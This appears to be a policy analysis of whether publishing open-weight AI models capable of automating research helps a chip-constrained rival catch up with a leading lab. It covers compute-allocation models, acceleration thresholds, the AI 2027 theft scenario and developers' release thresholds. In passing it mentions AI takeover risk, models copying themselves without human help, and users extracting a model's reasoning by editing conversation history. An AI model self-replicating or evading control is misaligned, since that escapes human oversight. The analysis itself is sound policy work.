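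OpenAI also provides some evidence that laboratories can easily switch chips between uses. On 7 August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning and similar work on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, where increased chip use offset about 85% of the fall.

Serving customers is the other big use of a commercial developer's chips. The Korea Times reports in *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026) that when Moonshot paused new subscriptions just after K3's launch, demand over the previous 48 hours had come close to the limits of its capacity, and many users found K3 noticeably slower than the leading US models. Liu and Zhang (2026) report in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge* that Moonshot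 said it would devote "all available computing resources" to existing subscribers. Taken literally, that would have left no chips for research, though the company may have meant only the chips it had already set aside for customers.

A launch-week rush is weak evidence of a lasting shortage, and Moonshot promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added capacity. But Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that serving K3 to millions of monthly users would probably cost Moonshot billions of dollars in chips and energy. Moonshot would have to split its chips between those users and automated researchers.

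A company can ease this competition by publishing its model's weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that open weights "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have invested in. Moonshot can keep more of its own chips for research if outside hosts serve some of its users, but it also loses some of the revenue that pays for those chips. A government laboratory with no customers would not face this trade-off.

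### Serving models on Chinese chips

Chinese-made chips can run large open models. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that SiliconFlow had DeepSeek's R1 running on Huawei's Ascend chips a couple of weeks after the model came out in January 2025. Later that year, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp supported chips from Huawei and another Chinese maker, Cambricon, from its release day. DeepSeek wrote some of its kernels in TileLang, a programming language meant to work on chips from different makers.

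K3 is a harder case, with more than four times R1's 671 billion parameters, but memory should not rule it out. The weights would fit on 13 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which have 128 gigabytes each, or on 22 if the serving software had to store them at 8 bits per parameter. Speed is harder to judge, because the chips have to exchange data constantly while they generate each token. Hugging Face gives no figures for how many tokens Chinese chips produce, so a rival that knows a model runs on a chip still can't tell from that how many agents the chip can support.

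Many of the newer Chinese chips are designed mainly for inference, according to Hugging Face. A rival could run its agents on those and keep its Nvidia chips for experiments. In the illustration, if the rival gains 20 units of domestic chips that can run agents but not experiments, it does best to run agents on those and on 30 of its original 100 units. Effort then rises 1.57 times instead of 1.34. Twenty units of general-purpose chips would give the same result, because the rival would want to use at least that many for agents anyway. A chip unsuited to training can therefore be as useful for automated research as a general-purpose one, until the rival has all the agents it wants. The obstacle is supply, since Huawei makes only a small fraction of the AI compute that Nvidia does.

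Chinese companies have also used domestic chips for some training. Hugging Face says that Baidu continued the pre-training of a model on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips, and that Ant Group trained models on a mix of Nvidia, Huawei and Cambricon hardware.

### Getting more from each chip

Agents can offset some of the compute they use by making the remaining work more efficient. They can write faster kernels, keep chips from sitting idle and adapt software to different hardware.

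In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Models have since become much better at optimization. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

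The test is good for comparing models, but Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speedup. The gain depends on how slow the starting code is. Code that can become 52 times faster must have started at less than 2% of its possible speed, and no laboratory would use such slow code for a large training run.

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels OpenAI uses to serve customers, in a system that engineers had already tuned, and that Sol's kernel work as a whole reduced serving costs by 20%. The same chips could then do 1.25 times as much. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on its draft model, a small model that proposes several tokens for the large one to check in a single pass. These experiments raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. OpenAI measured these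 gains itself and does not say how much its engineers contributed, but it did build extra software to check that the new kernels were correct.

In the illustration, a 20% fall in the compute needed to serve each agent would let the rival run 62.5 agents per unit instead of 50, raising its gain from 1.34 to 1.45 times. If experiments also became 1.25 times as efficient, the gain would be 1.62 times. Both improvements are useful, but much smaller than one might expect from the 52-fold test result.

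Part of the difference is that a kernel is only one piece of a larger process. If the kernel that K3 made about 2.5 times as fast took up 10% of a training run, the run would be only 6% shorter. The chip's peak speed also limits the gain. Code that starts at half of that speed can at most double in speed, and code that starts at 80% can get at most a quarter faster. In the illustration, doubling the efficiency of all the rival's chips would raise its effort to 2.46 times the starting level. The rival could do that once, and would then need better research methods or more hardware to go further.

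A rival may have more room for improvement than OpenAI, especially on domestic chips with less mature software. If its code ran at 20% of peak speed, the maximum speedup would be fivefold instead of twofold. Agents that can write kernels could also help move software from Nvidia chips to Huawei's, since the rival can check a translated kernel's output against the original's. But models were probably trained on far more code for Nvidia's chips, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 specifically to write kernels in two programming languages that OpenAI maintains, so success there does not guarantee success on Huawei's Ascend chips.

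Keeping chips busy may matter as much as making them faster. Anthropic describes a routine software upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the problem to a single debugging setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two to three days. A developer with few chips loses a larger share of its research when jobs fail, so this kind of help could benefit a rival more than the leader.

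### Smaller models as researchers

A developer can also save compute by switching to a smaller model, so chip speed does not limit how little compute an agent can use. On OpenAI's own set of AI research tests, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 41.9% in July 2026, about the same as the older GPT-5.5 at 41.7%. Luna cost a fifth as much per token. Prices are only a rough guide to the compute a model uses, but if compute fell as much as price and the same saving applied to the rival's agents, the rival could run 250 agents per unit instead of 50. Its gain would then be 2.6 times, more than it could get by doubling the efficiency of every chip.

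Luna is weaker on some tasks than its average suggests. It scored 22.4% on writing kernels, against 29.3% for GPT-5.5, and 29.6% on a short version of PostTrainBench, against 38.8%. A cheaper researcher may therefore be worse at exactly the tasks a rival needs. But GPT-5.6 Terra, at half the price of Sol, scored almost as well overall (56.3% against 57.9%) and slightly better on post-training.

Open models offer a similar choice. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to match GLM-5.2 on post-training tasks. The Qwen model uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so it needs roughly a thirty-fifth of K3's computation per token. It fits on a single H100 at 8 bits per parameter. It may need more tokens to finish a task, and its skill may not extend beyond post-training. But a rival that mainly wanted post-training engineers could do better with thousands of copies of a small specialist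 than with a few hundred copies of K3.

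## Whether faster research closes the gap with the leader

A release could speed up a rival's research and still leave the rival further behind the leader. In the allocation example, a rival that moved 40 of its 100 units of compute to automated researchers raised its research effort by about a third. It would advance faster than before, but the gap would narrow only if it also advanced faster than the leader. To overtake the leader, the rival would also have to turn its research into better models than the leader's, which takes training compute.

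### A leader with five times the chips

Suppose the leader has 500 units of research compute and the same 1,000 staff as the rival. One unit still runs either experiments or 50 automated researchers, and research effort is still the square root of the product of experiment compute and labor. The leader does best by using 240 units to run 12,000 automated researchers and the other 260 for experiments. This raises its research effort to 2.6 times the original level.

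| Who runs automated researchers | Leader's effort | Rival's effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 707 | 316 | 2.2 |
| Only the leader | 1,838 | 316 | 5.8 |
| Both | 1,838 | 424 | 4.3 |
| Only the rival | 707 | 424 | 1.7 |

If the leader automates its research and keeps the model private, its effort is 5.8 times the rival's. If it publishes the model, the ratio falls to 4.3, which is still almost twice what it was before either laboratory had agents. The rival does better than that only in the last row, where the leader has no automated researchers.

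At 50 agents per unit, each side's 1,000 people do as much work as 20 units' worth of agents. The leader in effect has 520 units to divide between labor and experiments, and the rival has 120, which gives the ratio of 4.3. Before automation, the leader couldn't turn its extra chips into labor, so five times the chips gave it only 2.2 times the effort. Once chips can supply labor too, the staff matter less and the ratio moves toward five. At 500 agents per unit, the staff are worth only two units and the ratio is 4.9.

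An advantage in staff also shrinks as the number of agents per unit rises. If the rival had 2,000 staff, the ratio would be 3.7 at 50 agents per unit and 4.8 at 500.

### What the result depends on

The original example uses an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labor and compute. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates were 2.58 and about zero, so the example should be tested with both high and low elasticities. The table below gives the leader's research effort as a multiple of the rival's.

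| Assumption | Neither automates | Only the leader | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.2 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Elasticity of 2.58 | 2.7 | 8.8 | 4.3 |
| Elasticity of 0.1, with the rival's staff matched to its chips | 1.1 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Elasticity of 0.1, with the leader's staff matched to its chips | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Only 5 agents per unit | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Leader's private agents twice as productive | 2.2 | 8.1 | 6.0 |
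| Leader's experiments five times as large | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

At an elasticity of 0.1, labor and compute are near-perfect complements, so the outcome depends on which laboratory is short of people. If 1,000 people are just enough to use the rival's 100 units, the leader can't use most of its chips before automation because it has nobody to design the extra experiments. Once agents can design them, the leader's effort roughly quadruples. The rival gains only 2.5% from the same agents because it had no idle chips.

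If 1,000 people are instead the right number for 500 units, the rival already has more staff than its experiments can occupy. It would do best to run no agents, so a release adds nothing to its research effort, while the leader gains about 6%.

When both laboratories automate, the leader's research effort is 4.3 times the rival's at three different elasticities, because both choose the same mix of labor and experiments and the leader has enough chips for 4.3 times as much of it. The ratio changes if the rival has so few chips that it would choose not to run agents, or if the leader's agents are better. The leader's agents are likely to be better, since a leader that publishes one model may already be using its successor. If its private agents are twice as productive as the published ones, the leader's effort is six times the rival's even after the release.

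The last row is the most favorable to the rival. It assumes that the leader needs larger experiments because it is trying to improve larger models, so both laboratories start with equal effort. Even then, automation puts the leader ahead by a factor of 1.9 with a release and 2.6 without one.

In every row, automation widens the leader's advantage, and a release either reverses part of the increase or has no effect. This result depends on the example's assumptions that both laboratories have the same number of staff and that each chip supplies the same amount of labor. If agents could do only part of a researcher's job, human researchers would matter for longer, and the ratio would rise more slowly.

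### Catching up with a fifth of the training compute

With a fifth of the leader's training compute, a rival needs five times the algorithmic efficiency to match the leader's models.

Suppose both laboratories start with equally good methods and improve them threefold a year. A release then speeds up the rival's research by 1.34 times and does nothing for the leader. If progress is proportional to effort, the rival's efficiency grows by a factor of 3^1.34, or about 4.4, each year. It gains on the leader by a factor of 1.45 a year, so

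years to catch up = ln 5 ÷ (0.34 × ln 3) ≈ 4.3

The rival would need to do research about 2.5 times as fast to catch up in one year. In the allocation example, that speedup required roughly 250 agents per unit instead of 50.

The threefold rate comes from a study of pre-training that Cunningham and colleagues use in their calculations. They also cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for all of model development, and a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that methods improved only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. The rival would catch up in about two years at the tenfold rate and in almost twelve at the 1.5-fold rate.

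Most of the other assumptions favor the rival. The leader has 2.2 times the rival's research effort, so assuming that both improve at the same rate implies that the rival borrows heavily from published work. The calculation also holds the ratio of training compute at five to one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. If the leader's grew fivefold a year and the rival's fourfold, catching up would take almost eleven years.

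The most important assumption is that the leader's research does not speed up. If agents make that research 2.6 times as fast, as in the two-laboratory example, the leader's efficiency grows about 17-fold a year. The rival's grows 4.4-fold, so the rival falls behind by a further factor of four every year. Without the release, that factor would be nearly six.

The rival could also discover a method good enough to close the gap without any speed-up from agents, but only while the leader lacked it. Once both laboratories had the method, the leader's final run would again be worth five times as much as the rival's. A compute-constrained rival that publishes its best methods, as Chinese laboratories often do, gives up this advantage almost immediately.

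Some methods are also worth more to the leader, because their benefit grows with the size of the training run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) calls these compute-dependent innovations.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how far a rival can get with a small training run. According to Josephson, its final training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or less than twelve days on 10,000 chips. Good methods had greatly reduced the compute needed to match GPT-4o's capability, but V3 reached that level seven months after GPT-4o did.

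### Wider access and a moving frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) would predict this pattern. The paper combines better algorithms and cheaper hardware into a single measure, the performance a developer gets per dollar of training compute. An improvement in this measure has two effects. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect raises what every developer can achieve on its existing budget, including the developer with the largest budget.

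Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three developers whose budgets stay constant. As efficiency improves, the developer with the largest budget reaches a new capability first, followed by the middle one and then the smallest. More developers gain the capability over time, but the largest still leads because it has developed more advanced ones by the time the others catch up.

The largest developers have increased their budgets fastest, which widens their lead. Pilz and colleagues write that GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. They add in a footnote that if models become good enough to help with research, leaders could deploy more and better automated workers and become even more efficient.

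The basic model assumes that developers can use only the models they train themselves. A release breaks that assumption, because the rival gets the capability at once instead of waiting until it can afford to train an equivalent model. This matters a lot if the capability is research skill, since the leader would otherwise have automated researchers to itself for a time. But to go beyond what the released model can do, the rival must train its own, and developers with larger budgets will again get there first.

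The lead can shrink if performance has a ceiling. Handwriting recognition passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that a larger budget brought almost no improvement. A 2026 brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy argues that low-budget or "meek" models should eventually approach the best ones even without a hard ceiling, because each additional dollar of training compute improves a model less than the one before.

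Whether that helps a rival depends on how one measures capability. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A fivefold difference in effective training compute corresponds to about 10 points at any scale, because over many orders of magnitude the score has risen by roughly the same amount each time compute was multiplied by the same factor. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Each additional dollar therefore adds fewer points, but a rival that always has a fifth of the leader's compute stays the same number of points behind.

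A ten-point gap may eventually matter little to someone who wants help with a tax return, but it will matter more in a contest between laboratories. Pilz and colleagues note that even a small performance advantage can bring large rewards when the aim is to beat an opponent, as in algorithmic trading.

### When acceleration sustains itself

So far, agents have given each laboratory a single boost in speed. But better methods produce better models, which can be better researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough for AI progress to keep speeding up with no growth in chips or human staff. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires

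return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because efficiency and inputs have both been roughly tripling every year. They set the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, so each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the capabilities index.

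For progress to accelerate, the remaining term has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so one more point of capability has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. At 15%, progress continues at the same pace. An additional point requires about 15% more efficiency, and because improvements get harder to find, making the next one just as quickly takes about 15% more research effort. Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the test for Anthropic would be whether switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

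Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain in productivity at about 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside its coding agent, Claude Code, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over the 16 points between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 is about 9% per point, compounded.

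They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% per point. The workers were also reporting on their own work, while research output also depends on experiments.

But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the entire fourfold improvement had come with the last nine points, each would have been worth about 15%, which is the threshold. AI progress was therefore probably not self-sustaining over the period as a whole, but the estimate is much less informative about the most recent models.

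Outside forecasters thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective training compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave an 8% chance.

### A small lead under acceleration

Below the threshold, the progress of a rival with a fixed stock of chips gradually slows unless it adds chips or people. Crossing the threshold would remove this disadvantage, because the rival could then keep accelerating on the hardware it had. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of chips, so a rival with the leader's model and methods could cross it at the same level of capability as the leader.

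The rival would still move more slowly than the leader. With 4.3 times less research effort, and assuming progress is proportional to effort, it would need thirteen months for an advance that took the leader three. Faster research would also turn a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. Suppose the rival always obtains the leader's methods six months late. When methods improve threefold a year, this delay leaves the rival's efficiency 1.7 times lower than the leader's. If the leader's research runs 2.6 times as fast, the same delay leaves it about 4.2 times lower, and if it runs five times as fast, almost 16 times lower.

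Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between developers could lead to large gaps in capability and power. In that case, with regular releases, each one would give the rival a bigger improvement than the last, but if the delay before release stayed the same, the rival would also be further behind the leader each time.

The leader's income could widen the gap further. More capable models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues say this loop already operates within AI companies. Export controls weaken it for a Chinese rival, because extra revenue does not give the company permission to buy the best chips.

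The acceleration might also be what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt", which ends once agents have improved the parts of AI development that are easy to test. A rival could use the slower period afterwards to catch up on methods, though it would still have fewer chips. The leader would keep its advantage only if it had used the spurt to gain something durable, such as customers or more hardware.

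### Efficiency, capability and the limits of staff

In the October 2026 paper on efficiency and capability, Tadepalli is less sure that AI is below the threshold. In that model, progress accelerates on fixed chips and staff only if two returns are both greater than 1. The return to efficiency is how many times agents' output per unit of compute doubles each time cumulative research doubles. The return to capability is defined similarly, but for the most research that would be possible if agents were unlimited and people did only the tasks that AI could not.

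The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. The efficiency estimate is close to 1 because it is the ratio of two similar growth rates. Each year, agents have become about 2.5 times as efficient, while research staff at frontier laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon's growth and the lengths of METR's test tasks together suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. Tadepalli counts only the 46% of the horizon's growth that comes from better software, because the question is what would happen if chips were held fixed.

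Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an acceleration, because the simulations draw from ranges meant to cover conflicting published estimates. The return to efficiency alone could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli's result is therefore compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues. Both results put current progress near the threshold, with margins of error wide enough that it could be on either side.

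The model also applies to two laboratories with equal staff and unequal chips. If efficiency is the tighter limit, research capacity eventually becomes proportional to the number of chips, so a leader with five times the chips does five times the research with the same methods. If capability is the tighter limit, both laboratories end up waiting for people to do the tasks that AI cannot, so research capacity depends on staff and the rival is at no disadvantage. Efficiency was usually the tighter limit in the simulations, so the leader usually has the advantage in this model.

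The model leaves out compute for experiments and training, though, which is a serious omission for a rival short of chips. It also assumes that AI never takes over all research tasks, and it treats an AI with better research judgment than any person as only a more efficient worker. The data on staff and efficiency come from different periods, which matters because their ratio is so close to 1.

### A stolen model as a thought experiment

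The best-known account of a rival that has a model capable of AI research but is short of chips is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* describes month by month how AI could come to automate its own development. The leader is an American company called OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, gets the model by theft instead of from a release.

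In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 and is six months behind the leader. The government merges its AI companies' research and starts concentrating chips at a single site, which holds 40% of the national stock by February 2027. That would be just under 5% of the world total. The 12% figure is more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, which left out smuggled and rented chips.

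*AI 2027* expresses research speed as a multiplier on algorithmic progress. At a multiplier of 1.5, a laboratory makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 with Agent-1 in early 2026 and 3 with Agent-2 in January 2027. China considers stealing Agent-1, which would speed up its research by nearly 50%, but waits and steals Agent-2 in February. By March, OpenBrain has Agent-3 and a multiplier of 4.

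If the theft gives DeepCent the full multiplier, its research becomes three times as fast. Assume also that each company would improve its methods threefold a year without AI help. Before the theft, OpenBrain's methods improve 27-fold a year and DeepCent's threefold, so the gap grows by a factor of nine a year. Afterwards, DeepCent's methods also improve 27-fold a year, but OpenBrain, now using Agent-3, improves its own 81-fold. The gap then grows by a factor of three a year, so DeepCent falls behind more slowly but doesn't catch up.

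Even this may be too favorable to the thief. The speed-up of nearly 50% that the thief would get from Agent-1 is almost the same as OpenBrain's own, as if it depended only on the model. In the two-laboratory example, the same agents made the leader's research 2.6 times as fast and the rival's only 1.34 times, because the leader could run six times as many of them. The scenario partly reflects this problem, since DeepCent "scrambles to get Agent-2 running efficiently" after the theft.

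A release would probably help a rival less than this theft helps DeepCent. China takes the leader's best internal model within weeks, while a developer can wait to publish a model until it has a better one. China has also been collecting OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for years. But in response to the theft, the United States launches cyberattacks on DeepCent, and OpenBrain tightens its security. A rival that downloads a published model faces neither and may also get a technical report.

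Whitfill and Wu list *AI 2027* among the forecasts that a shortage of experimental compute would undermine. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, replies in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently, and that algorithms account for about half of AI scaling since 2020. Gundlach and colleagues' findings on scale weaken the claim about algorithms.

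The scenario also allows for some bottlenecks. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, yet its algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI. If the bottlenecks were tighter, AI would speed up both companies' research less. The theft would then help DeepCent less, but OpenBrain's lead would also grow more slowly.

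*AI 2027* has since moved its dates back. Notes added to it explain that, at publication, 2027 was its single most likely year for artificial general intelligence and its median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025, its median date for an AI that outperforms the best human coders moved back by a further year and a half. A delay would not by itself change who gains from a stolen model, but the ratio of chips could change in the meantime. Going by Epoch AI's projections for Huawei, Chinese production will not shift that ratio much in the rival's favor before 2029.

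## What a release adds, and where the line on releasing is drawn

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent gains a lot from stealing Agent-2 because it has nothing as good of its own. A real rival might already have a similar model or be able to buy access to one. The fifth premise, that a release supplies capacity the rival would otherwise lack, depends on how good these alternatives are.

### What the rival would have anyway

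The marginal contribution of a release is the difference it makes to the rival:

marginal contribution = rival's progress with the release − rival's progress with its best alternative

In the example of a rival with 100 units of compute, a model that let it run 50 automated researchers per unit multiplied its research effort by 1.34, and one that let it run 100 per unit multiplied it by 1.74. If a developer published the second model, a rival with no research model would gain 74%, while a rival that already had the first model would gain 30%. If the published model could run just 55 automated researchers per unit, the rival that already had the first model would gain about 3%.

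The gain also lasts only until the rival would have had an equally good model without the release. Suppose that takes four months, Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. Speeding up from 1.34 to 1.74 times its original pace for four months would give the rival about 1.6 months of extra progress, measured at the original pace. A rival that started with no research model would gain about three months.

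Insight is an exception, since even a laboratory that already has a better model can copy a kernel or an attention design.

A rival could also pay for access to a closed model, which would leave its own chips free for experiments but would be expensive. At $22.50 an hour, the rate in Anthropic's supervision project, 2,000 agents working 2,000 hours each would cost $90 million a year, almost two thirds of what MiniMax spent on all its R&D compute.

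The rival could instead use a closed model's outputs to train its own. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of doing this with American models, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). Moonshot denied it, and several AI researchers questioned whether the accusation was technically plausible. Anthropic reported in October that others had tried to copy Claude's abilities on an industrial scale. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes Anthropic's countermeasures, which include stopping users from editing the conversation history to extract Claude's reasoning.

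Such defenses don't work on published weights, because a rival can generate as many training examples as its chips allow and nobody can cut it off. So as closed laboratories get better at preventing copying, a rival would gain more from an open release of the same model.

### Open models by country

In 2026 the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese developers. They include Moonshot's K3 and K3.1 Pro, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The best American models are mostly closed, while comparable Chinese ones are mostly open (The Straits Times, *As the US ups the stakes on AI*). On PostTrainBench, K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came closer to the closed models than any other open models did, but both scored about ten points below Anthropic's Fable 5.

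Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. But downloads are a poor guide to a model's research ability, because many users want a small model that is cheap to run.

American developers are still pursuing open models. Meta, whose Llama models Chinese laboratories once studied, kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed but plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). If version 1.2 is worse at research than K3.1 Pro, it will give a leading Chinese laboratory little additional research labor. Publishing Fable 5 would probably add much more, provided the rival had enough chips to run it.

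When a Chinese lab publishes a model, OpenAI and Anthropic gain mostly insight, because they have better models to use as researchers. Other Chinese labs can also gain labor and embodied compute if their own models are weaker. An American company with plenty of chips but no frontier model of its own could well gain the most labor.

An open-weight release gives countries without a frontier laboratory a model they could not have trained. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten built Japan's largest model on DeepSeek V3 and that Singapore's Sea-Lion is based on Qwen.

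The publisher gives up its exclusive use of the model but may gain customers. Cheung and Wang quote Li Zixuan of Zhipu AI as saying that openness made the company famous and that Americans would not otherwise trust a Chinese company's paid service. But Alibaba withheld the weights when it released its latest flagship Qwen model, as Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. If other Chinese developers did the same, Chinese laboratories without a comparable model would have fewer alternatives, and an American release would be worth more to them.

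### Greenblatt's threshold

In June 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* that publishing weights will probably do more harm than good once models can significantly accelerate AI research. He suggested a threshold of "perhaps 1.5x faster algorithmic progress" and would also draw the line at models that can survive and copy themselves without human help.

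Greenblatt thinks releasing open models below that level is probably beneficial on balance, even if they can help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that such releases would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly through a small chance of a severe pandemic. In his view, they also help researchers outside the AI companies work on keeping AI under control and make the public more aware of what AI can do.

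This judgment depends on how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. That is about 1.6 billion people, so cutting the risk by one part in 16,000 would save as many lives in expectation as a year of open release would take. Someone who thought a takeover very unlikely could accept the rest of his argument and still oppose such releases.

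The case for release is weaker for models that speed up AI research, because they could help outsiders advance AI's general capabilities. Greenblatt thinks this is probably harmful, since it would bring forward the very powerful systems he fears most. He does not explain how he arrived at the figure of 1.5. He also objects to releases that reveal important algorithmic advances to competitors, but notes that most AI companies leak so much that this concern will seldom be decisive.

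He is concerned with faster AI progress in general, while the argument about a compute-constrained rival is about who makes that progress. The same model can be above the threshold for one laboratory and below it for another. In the two-laboratory example, the leader's research becomes 1.5 times as fast once a unit of compute can run about 14 agents. The rival, with a fifth of the chips, needs about 69 agents per unit for the same speedup. Any test of whether a model has crossed the threshold therefore has to specify how many chips its user has.

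It isn't clear whether the best closed models have crossed the line. If labor and chips have equal weight in research and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips needs 2.25 times the labor to do research 1.5 times as fast. The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported would double the speed of research, but the smaller gains in METR's survey would make it only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. These figures ignore the chips that the agents use, so the real gains would be lower.

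Greenblatt doubts that campaigning against open release is worthwhile, even for models above his threshold. He guesses that large companies and governments will not want to publish such capable models anyway, and a campaign would mean a hard fight with the many supporters of open models. He is also unconvinced that opposing earlier, less harmful releases would set a useful precedent. He would rather press companies to keep their existing safety commitments and be honest about the risks.

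He admits that a company could have commercial reasons to publish models at any level of capability. For example, free models increase demand for chips and cloud computing, which benefits the companies that sell them. Since then, Alibaba has withheld its flagship's weights, but Moonshot has published K3.1 Pro and Meta plans to publish Muse Spark 1.2.

### The case for release

Open weights let outside safety researchers retrain a model however they like, stop it from refusing requests and examine its internal activity, which ordinary paid access does not allow. But Greenblatt points out that this benefit would be much smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

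Competition is another argument for release. GZERO Media reported that more than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote to the US administration in July to oppose restrictions on Chinese open models. They argued that a ban would weaken competition and leave customers dependent on a few suppliers. Microsoft and Nvidia stand to sell more cloud computing and chips if open models spread, which is a reason to check their claims. But a business that can switch suppliers or run a model itself does have more bargaining power.

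The concern about dependence extends to political power. In the two-laboratory example, publishing the model cut the leader's advantage in research effort from 5.8 times to 4.3 times. Estimates of research speed can't settle whether that is good or bad. Someone worried about Chinese progress would see the smaller advantage as a drawback of release, while someone worried that one company or government could control the most advanced AI would see it as a benefit.

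Supporters of release also argue that one developer's restraint achieves little because another will publish instead. Just Security argues that restricting American open models would probably not slow China, and would shift users around the world to Chinese models. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) recommend stronger US support for open models to counter China's influence.

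This argument is convincing for models no better than those already available, but releasing one would give a rival little extra research labor, so a ban would prevent little. The argument is weak for a model well ahead of every open alternative, because no one else can publish a substitute until they catch up. An American model about as good as K3.1 Pro could increase American influence abroad by winning users from Chinese developers, without giving their laboratories much new capacity.

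### Developers' own thresholds

The 2025 safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treated AI research ability as a potential danger and set thresholds for it. OpenAI's lower threshold was a model that helped each of its researchers as much as a highly capable mid-career engineer would. Anthropic's was a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely. Google DeepMind's was a model whose use had substantially accelerated AI progress.

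All three companies planned to respond mainly by protecting the weights better against theft, which in practice rules out open release. Meta said in its 2025 framework that it would not release a model that reached its high-risk level. But the framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so a model could have been excellent at AI research without reaching that level.

Greenblatt thought Anthropic's lower threshold probably corresponded to somewhat more than a 1.5-fold speed-up. If so, a model could be too dangerous to publish by his standard before it reached Anthropic's threshold. The difference has had little practical effect so far, because Anthropic keeps its models closed anyway.

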